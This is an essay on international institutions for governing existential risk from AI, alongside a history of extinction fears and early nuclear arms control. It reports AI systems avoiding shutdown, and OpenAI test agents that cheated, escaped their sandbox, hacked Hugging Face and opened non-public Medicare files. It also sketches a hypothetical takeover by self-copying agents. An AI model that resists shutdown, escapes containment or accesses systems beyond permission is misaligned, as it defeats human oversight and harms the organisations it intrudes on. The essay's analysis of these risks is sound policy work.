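# International institutions for governing existential risk from AI, and the lessons of earlier technologies

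## What is existential risk from AI, and why might it need international rules?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some researchers and officials now count advanced artificial intelligence among the possible causes, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. They are mostly concerned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer expert-level scientific questions and, when set up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes the worst case as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", a phrase it takes from an international scientific report. Governments disagree about whether each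 can deal with that danger alone or they need common rules, and about what kind of body should oversee such rules.

An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters because it is permanent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. A disaster that killed a billion people today would be the worst in history, but the survivors could still rebuild. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody to rebuild, or leaves people who never regain control over their own future. Aviation and medicine became safer largely because people studied accidents and changed the rules, but that method fails if humanity can't recover from the accident. In practice, it is hard to draw the line between the two kinds of disaster, since nobody knows how much destruction a civilisation can take before recovery becomes impossible. Official documents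 also tend to use the term "catastrophic" for both recoverable and permanent harm, so a warning of catastrophe is not necessarily a warning of extinction.

### Three pathways

Writers most often name three ways in which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. One is deliberate misuse to make weapons that kill on a mass scale. Suppose a small group wants to cause as many deaths as possible but has only one member with laboratory training. A capable model provides the knowledge they lack, which once would have required a team of specialists. The group releases an engineered disease in several cities, doctors take weeks to recognise it, and food supply and government break down in one country after another. Developers take the early steps of this scenario seriously, and in 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices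 make biological or chemical weapons. The later steps are much less certain. Making a pathogen takes materials and manual skill as well as information, and even a terrible disease would have to reach remote settlements and people who had isolated themselves to cause extinction.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. Suppose a company lets several thousand AI agents run its research and data centres. Training rewarded the agents for finishing tasks, which they cannot do if they are switched off, so they learned to avoid interruption. They copy themselves to rented machines abroad and hide the traces. Meanwhile, governments and other firms put similar systems in charge of power grids and factories. When people eventually try to shut the systems down, they cannot, and from then on people no longer decide how the world's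 resources are used.

Experiments support parts of that story. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported in July that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. A later brief from the panel, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, distinguishes this from ordinary error. Greater competence reduces failures caused by ignorance, but it can make the problem worse when a system's actions consistently serve a conflicting goal, because the system gets better at pursuing that goal.

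The remaining pathway is conflict or a seizure of power. During a crisis between two nuclear powers, one side's autonomous agent might enter the other's command network without orders from anyone. The second government, with only minutes to decide, could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack and launch. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, told the US state-funded broadcaster VOA that news of any AI incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. A seizure of power could involve far less violence. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, and a government or company with a large lead in AI could replace many of them. The UN panel warns that concentrated AI capability could enable "authoritarian capture". That would count as existential only if the regime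 met the demanding condition of being both worldwide and impossible to remove.

Nobody can say with authority how likely these outcomes are. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The documents of 2026 have not resolved this disagreement. The UN panel's July report, which has the broad agreement of its members, states that the distance between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. The panel's co-chairs have been blunter when speaking for themselves. Maria Ressa called the risks to societies, security and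 the human species already "too high", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that catastrophe is likely.

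### Two incidents in 2026

Much of the recent argument is based on two events, both involving agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing internally. In July the company was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents tried to cheat on the test. They got out of the environment meant to isolate them, and from 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They reached dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

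According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until 20 July, four days later, when its staff connected the intrusion to an alarm that had gone off at OpenAI the day before. The company notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July.

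The second event happened before the first but became public after it. On 18 June, already the morning of the 19th in Australia, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the Australian agency in charge on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff there first saw the message a day later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, were told on 19 September. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's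 complaint about the delay appeared in reports such as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Both events were small by the standard of the three pathways. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face case is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver possibility, it says, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but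 adds that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

No international rule required OpenAI to contain such tests to any particular standard, to warn a foreign government whose systems its agents had entered, or to do so by a deadline. No international rule gave outsiders a right to investigate, either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face incident, but at OpenAI's request and only for the week from 7 to 13 July. A rule might have made only a limited difference. If OpenAI had had to notify Australia as soon as it recorded the Medicare breach, Canberra would have gained about four weeks, perhaps a little more. Nobody had noticed the breach in the eight weeks before that, and the last nine days of delay occurred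 inside the Australian government.

### The argument for international rules

The argument rests on four premises of unequal strength. The first is that harm from AI crosses borders. The Medicare breach is a small, clear case, in which a Californian company's test ended in an Australian government system. Hugging Face is weaker evidence, since both companies are based in the United States. An engineered disease or an escaped AI system would spread further. However, plenty of cross-border harm does not call for new global institutions, because the injured state applies its own law. Australia already prohibits computer intrusion, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes a task force that is considering whether the company broke that law and whether the law is still adequate. This objection is fair for harms of that size but much weaker for an existential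 harm, because prosecution afterwards would be useless and the injured state has no authority over the laboratory beforehand.

Frontier developers are also concentrated in a few countries. The UN panel's July report puts the United States at 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China at 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Supporters of international rules conclude that most of humanity is exposed to decisions it cannot influence. The best objection to their argument rests on the same concentration. If so few states host the developers, good national law in two or three of them might be enough, and a treaty among more than 190 would be a slow way to reach a handful of companies. California and the European Union already place binding duties on frontier developers, according to Biometric Update's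 *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. National governments can also act quickly, at a speed that seems very unlikely for a treaty body. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company, unable to check nationality in real time, switched both off for every user for 18 days.

There are several replies to the national-law objection. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, argues that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models, since other countries are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure with no say in how developers make or release it. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration. The number of states that matter may also grow, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including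 open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and nobody can recall a model once its files are public. Even if Washington and Beijing each passed a strict law, each would still want to know whether the other was enforcing it. Scholefield and colleagues point out that checking compliance will probably need cooperation between countries, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. The national-law objection therefore seems to me a serious obstacle to proposals for a universal treaty, but a much smaller one to an understanding between the main AI powers.

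The third premise is that competition discourages states from acting alone. A state that slows its developers down for safety's sake fears that a rival will overtake it, and game theorists model this as a race in which neither side benefits from being cautious alone. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in a discussion reported by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The fear that makes international rules necessary may also prevent states from agreeing to them. Washington has rejected global governance of AI, and McGuire thought the modest results of the US–China summit in late September might be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on. Those results included a plan for a channel to report dangerous AI incidents, but even this depends on national law because, as the consultant Paul Triolo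 told VOA, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The premise can also be overstated. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs after the Hugging Face incident without waiting for any rival to do the same, though a short delay after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of what a state would do over several years.

The last premise is that those who know about dangers share too little of what they know. The UN panel's September brief finds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare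 breach without the company's email. But disclosure does happen without a treaty. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood added 91 pages. Disclosure can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system can help the next attacker. Both points favour confidential reporting with fixed deadlines, a modest remedy that needs far less agreement among states than a world regulator would.

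### Treaties, organisations, soft law and clubs

International rules can take several forms. One is a treaty, a written agreement that is binding under international law, but only on the states that have formally accepted it. No world police force enforces treaties. If a state breaks one, the other parties can protest, retaliate or, if the treaty provides for it, go to court. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, a type of treaty that sets general duties first and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols.

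An international organisation is a standing body with member states, staff, a budget and a defined task. AI proposals most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. Unlike a written agreement alone, such a body can continuously gather information and call governments together, but it has only the powers its members give it.

Soft law covers declarations, standards and pledges that are not legally binding. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which calls for mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders signed it, but the leaders of the United States and China did not. States can agree on such a text in weeks because a signatory that ignores it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

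A club is an agreement among a limited group of states, often with benefits reserved for members. Countries that make advanced chips might, for example, adopt common safety rules and sell their best chips only to states that accept them. Outsiders would have a reason to join, or to build a rival supply. The forms overlap, since a club can rest on a treaty and an organisation can issue soft law. The UN General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI by resolution, without a new treaty. The panel can publish its findings but cannot oblige governments or companies to act on them.

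## How did earlier technologies shape ideas of human extinction?

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but the idea that humanity could vanish permanently is only two or three centuries old. In the older stories, something of value always survives, such as a god, an afterlife or a renewed creation. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, finds the same belief among ancient philosophers. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing but believed that time eventually replaces whatever nature loses. The historian Arthur Lovejoy later called one form of this belief the principle of plenitude, which holds that the universe is as full of worthwhile things as it can be. Moynihan argues that people had to give up that assumption before they could see extinction as a real loss.

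Fossils did much to make human extinction conceivable. In the 1790s the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the bones of mammoths and other large animals with those of living species, and concluded that the animals no longer existed anywhere. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species. Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, also credits demography, which treated humanity as a single population, and probability theory, which let people estimate dangers that had never occurred. Novelists soon used the idea. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), which The Conversation's *The end of the world* calls the first full-length novel on human extinction, a plague that nobody intended wipes out humanity while the rest of nature carries on. Moynihan dates the first speculation about extinction by human action to 1844, when the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an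 overcrowded, exhausted humanity blowing itself up.

In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres places the decisive changes later and describes them as a series of shocks. The second law of thermodynamics, which physicists worked out in the 1850s, implied that the sun would burn out, just as many educated Europeans were losing their religious belief that humanity could not end. Nuclear testing in 1954 then made extinction an immediate danger. In 1980 a team of scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and the discovery of a crater in Mexico about ten years later persuaded most doubters that nature could be dangerous on that scale too.

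Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) and Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) cover much of the same history. Moynihan regards the discovery that humanity could go extinct as one of its greatest achievements, since people can only take responsibility for a future they know they could lose, while Torres regards it as a succession of traumas. They also disagree about when the idea emerged, partly because they count different things. *The Last Man* appeared a quarter of a century before the second law of thermodynamics, so Moynihan is right that writers could imagine extinction early. Torres has the better case on when large numbers of people believed in it, because earlier scares about comets or sunspots rested on little evidence. The later date matters more for a history of regulation, since governments rarely act on a danger that only novelists and philosophers know about.

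### Machines as successors

Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made it easier to imagine another species replacing humanity, and the English writer Samuel Butler soon applied the idea to machines. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, he argued that people were improving machines as they improved cattle, and would end up depending on them as horses and dogs depend on people. He finished by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter is partly satire, but it describes a process that later writers took seriously, in which people gradually hand over control because each step is useful at the time.

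Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers from a flesh-like material, governments use them as soldiers, and the robots kill everyone except one man. The play is at least as much about how owners treat labour as about technology. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the themes of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, they paired the hope of using machines to dominate others with the fear of an uprising, and the hope of a life without work with the fear of becoming obsolete. They argue that control determines whether people feel the hope or the fear. Their scheme describes the stories well, but it can't show how likely an uprising is. Fiction probably also gives audiences a poor idea of how a machine might do harm, because a robot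 that resents its owners makes better drama than a software fault.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of control systems called cybernetics, warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that machines could be dangerous without rebelling. If a machine acts too fast for its operators to interrupt, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and that the process could repeat rapidly in an "intelligence explosion". Good called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He nevertheless opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one soon. Neither paper led to a public campaign.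 The machines did not exist, and the hydrogen bomb already gave people in the 1960s a reason to fear extinction.

### The bomb

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes "atomic bombs" that destroy the world's great cities, after which the survivors create a world government. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that absorbs a neutron releases more neutrons to strike other atoms, and he later assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. He recalled that Wells had shown him what the idea might lead to. This is only his own recollection, and it better explains why he kept the idea secret than how he arrived at it. *Nuclear Fear* (1988), by the historian Spencer Weart, argues more broadly that journalists and novelists had written about radioactivity since the early 1900s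 as a force that could either perfect the world or end it, using images partly taken from alchemy. The public had therefore imagined atomic doom decades before the first bomb was built.

In 1942 physicists tried to calculate whether an atomic bomb could end human life by igniting the atmosphere. Edward Teller, who was working on the American bomb, feared that an explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained in a report dated 1946 that the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so the fire would die out. They still recommended more research because there was little experimental evidence. The first test, in July 1945, did not ignite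 the air. But a few scientists had assessed a risk to everyone on Earth in secret, so nobody outside the project could check their work.

After Hiroshima, some of those scientists tried to influence what governments did with the weapon. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and campaigned for international control of atomic energy, which was also the stated aim of the failed Baruch Plan of 1946. In 1947 the magazine put a clock on its cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The editors later began to move the hands in response to events, starting from her setting. The Clock now takes in climate change, biology and AI as well as nuclear war. In January 2026 the magazine's board of experts set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, according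 to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The Clock is a good record of what this group of experts worried about but a poor measure of danger, since the hands did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, put the yield at 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew. Instruments detected particles from the explosion in North America, India, Europe and Australia.

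Torres argues that after Bravo the fear changed "almost overnight" from the ruin of civilisation to the death of the species. The Doomsday Clock offers some support, since its editors warned when they moved the hands in 1953 that midnight would strike for "Western civilization". However, Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* describes a wave of public concern about human survival as early as 1945, and in 1950 Szilard warned that a "cobalt bomb", designed to spread lethal radiation, could kill everyone. The change was therefore less sudden than Torres suggests. Bravo did add physical evidence, which scientists could find in the rain and later in milk.

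On 23 December 1954, the philosopher Bertrand Russell drew on that evidence when he told a radio audience of about eight million that a war with many hydrogen bombs would bring "universal death", quickly for a few and slowly for the rest. He then drafted the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died and Russell released in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories asked readers to think as members of a biological species rather than of a nation, and asked governments to give up war. They wrote that nobody knew how far lethal fallout would spread, but that the best authorities thought a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and American scientists could meet from 1957. In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote that humanity as a whole had become "killable". He also thought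 that people could now build things whose effects they could not imagine or feel, which would explain why so many carried on as before.

Governments tried to persuade their citizens that they could survive a nuclear war. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, a study of American opinion, describes air-raid drills in schools and the Kennedy administration's distribution of 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. Boyer thinks this emphasis on preparation fed the anxiety, and the booklet itself was a hurried response to a flood of panicky requests after Kennedy's alarming speech on Berlin in 1961. Fiction made the official message harder to believe. In *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's 1957 novel, fallout from a war in the north drifts south to the last survivors in Australia. When the film version appeared in December 1959, Leo Hoegh, the US civil defence director, complained to the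 cabinet that it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness". Other officials feared that it would make audiences want radical solutions. Hoegh had an interest in saying so, but his worry was reasonable. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, an essay on recurring fears of extinction, makes the similar point, from a different political position, that people who regard their doom as certain have little reason to try to prevent it.

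### Did fear of fallout produce the 1963 test ban?

The best-known case of nuclear fear changing policy is the treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three powers had been negotiating in Geneva since 31 October 1958. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* doesn't fit this chronology, because it says that testing resumed in 1961 after a pause of nearly three years and that public concern about fallout then finally forced governments to negotiate. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, Washington suggested a ban that left out underground tests, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it until the late spring of 1963. A good explanation of the treaty has to account for his change of mind as well as for the public concern.

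Fallout is a good explanation for the public demand to stop nuclear testing. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone, began to appear in American wheat and milk. SANE, the largest American group against testing, ran newspaper advertisements and filled Madison Square Garden, and by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the pause in testing to continue. Most of the campaign concerned leukaemia and genetic damage, so it is better evidence of people's fear for their own children than of fear for the species.

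Official papers suggest that leaders responded more to the controversy than to the medical evidence. In May 1954 President Eisenhower told his advisers that a pause in testing would help because everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed health, although its own studies had raised doubts. Oxford University Press (2013) likewise argues that the burst of testing in 1962 showed how little the health arguments influenced governments, although they did respond to fallout as a political problem.

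Fear of fallout was not the only reason the test ban treaty came in 1963. The public had worried about fallout since the mid-1950s, yet the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Then the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments. Kennedy also feared the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and said in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb. They were also quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese. This account relies mostly on American documents, which are better evidence of Kennedy's motives than of Khrushchev's.

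The terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty don't show whether governments were more concerned about fallout or verification, because either concern alone could have led a government to accept a ban that exempted underground tests. Banning underground tests would have required inspectors to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year and came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Exempting underground tests removed this dispute, because countries can detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance. The treaty still banned the tests that spread most of the fallout.

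On balance, fear of fallout put a test ban on the agenda and made even a partial ban worth having, but it does not explain why Moscow agreed in 1963. The campaign also worked through private contacts, which polls would not show. Norman Cousins, a co-chair of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the June 1963 speech that Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt. Peace and Health Blog (2023), which published Wittner's essay, credits Cousins with overcoming Khrushchev's suspicions.

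The treaty then changed what the public feared. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had once drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after 25 turned up in the spring of 1964. The treaty was probably not the only cause, since the Cuban crisis had also passed. The poll question also measured how people ranked problems, not how strongly they feared them. Still, the danger had not fallen as far as public concern, because testing continued underground and both arsenals kept improving. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests more expensive. In the Wilson Center's *Political Fallout*, Toshihiro Higuchi describes it as one of the first international agreements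 on a global environmental problem. It was much more successful as an environmental agreement, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

### Nuclear winter and the loss of the future

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, as relations between Washington and Moscow worsened. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that extinction is more than a very large number of deaths, because it also prevents every later generation from being born. He admitted that nobody could prove a nuclear war would kill everyone, but he thought that with so much at stake, the possibility alone meant people had no right to gamble. This is a strong reason for caution about a well-supported danger. But the same reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice if it were applied to any imaginable danger, so it can't replace an estimate of how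 likely the danger is.

In December 1983 five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, published estimates in *Science* of how much sunlight the smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block. They modelled wars of different sizes, with a central scenario of 5,000 megatons. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, the cloud circled the Earth within one or two weeks, light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could drop to between −15°C and −25°C. The most surprising result was that just 100 megatons exploded over large cities could start enough fires to keep land below freezing for months, even in summer. If that was right, a country that launched a nuclear attack could ruin itself even if its enemy never fired back.

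The model was crude, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air and leaving out the oceans, which store heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found much milder cooling and judged a global apocalypse extremely unlikely. Later models again produced severe cooling, this time lasting for years, and in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Billions would still be alive, so the evidence that nuclear winter would be a catastrophe is much stronger than the evidence that it would cause extinction. The political effect of the research is also uncertain. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said long afterwards that it had encouraged him to act, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range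 missiles to his and Ronald Reagan's leadership and to protests in Western Europe.

### AI joins the list

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped these dangers under the name "existential risk". His examples included nuclear war, engineered disease and a badly programmed superintelligence. He counted the first atomic test as the first human-made existential risk, because of the fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Unlike Schell, he included permanent losses short of extinction, and his definition refers to intelligent life originating on Earth rather than to humanity. Read literally, this means that if Butler's machines replaced people and flourished, it might not count as a catastrophe, so governments have a good reason to define the risk in terms of human beings.

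Others have asked whose future such definitions protect. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, points out that the word "eugenics" never appears in Moynihan's *X-Risk*, although several interwar British thinkers, including the biologist Julian Huxley, wanted to prevent extinction through controlled breeding. Harper argues that "the good of the species" has served before as an excuse for deciding which people matter, though he does not accuse today's researchers of the same aims.

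Another objection is that this history overlooks peoples whose worlds have already ended. The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro write that for the native peoples of the Americas, the world ended five centuries ago. The philosopher Kyle Whyte, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, argues that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Extinction is still different, since it would leave no descendants. But the objection is a valid correction to the usual history, which mainly records what Europeans and North Americans feared for themselves. For example, the Bravo test, which made Russell fear for the species, also forced the people of Rongelap to leave their atoll.

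On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no mechanism, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 had also relied on famous names, but its signatories could cite a bomb that had exploded and fallout that scientists had measured. The 2023 signatories were mostly warning about systems that nobody had built, and some of them ran the companies trying to build them. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that talk of extinction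 makes the companies' products seem more powerful than they are and distracts from harm that AI already does.

The public was receptive by then. Torres cites a survey from around that time in which 55% of Americans were somewhat or very worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The older movement of scientists has since taken up the subject. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican, where they warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about survival and urged world leaders to halt both arms races (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

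## What happened when states tried to control nuclear technology?

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states to find a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had the bomb, so the commission could achieve little until the US government decided what it would give up. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare an offer and gave the detailed work to five consultants, who finished it in under eight weeks. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and their leading scientist, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

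### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. Most people who wanted to control the bomb in 1945 had such a ban in mind, and these consultants had also started with that idea.

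Mines, refineries and reactors operate in much the same way whether their product ends up in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have had to judge a government's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch the staff as well as the meters. Few good scientists would want such a job. Inspectors also couldn't search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Governments that suspected each other of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

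The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should control all dangerous nuclear activities, including every uranium and thorium mine, the refineries and all plants able to make bomb material. The authority would also do research on explosives, so that nobody could know more about the subject than its own staff. Governments and companies could still run laboratories and power stations of a safe design, under licence. This would have made inspection much easier, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The scheme relied on uranium being necessary for any bomb, and it is doubtful whether computer chips could be the same kind of bottleneck for AI.

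The authority would have had no significant army. The consultants wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If a government seized those on its own soil, everyone else would have clear warning, and its rivals could take over similar plants on theirs. The consultants wanted to ensure that no country would be far behind if the system broke down, though they did not claim to have made cheating impossible.

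The consultants' report had two serious weaknesses. First, it relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that other scientists attacked the idea within weeks and that it has never worked as hoped. Second, the consultants left the order of steps to the diplomats. The United States could keep making bombs until some later, unspecified stage. The consultants believed that the timetable would affect only whether other countries accepted the plan, not whether it could work. They were right, but the talks soon broke down over the timetable.

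### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote the plan. On 14 June 1946 he opened his speech to the commission by telling the delegates that they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

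Baruch kept the authority but left much of the mining and refining to private companies under inspection. He added a survey of uranium resources as a first step, which mattered most to the Soviet Union because its deposits were secret. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. Baruch wanted penalties that were "immediate and certain", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, and he wanted no country to be able to veto them. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a decision, and the Soviet Union was usually outnumbered there.

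Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after a system of control was working and the penalties were in place. The Australian minister H. V. Evatt sent the text home in a cable now titled *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. All states would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law. Two committees under the Security Council would exchange information and oversee compliance, and the Council's permanent members would keep their veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and plants while the Americans still had their bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone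 could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

The quarrel over the veto was largely pointless. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out in September that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But by then Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that he had little room to compromise.

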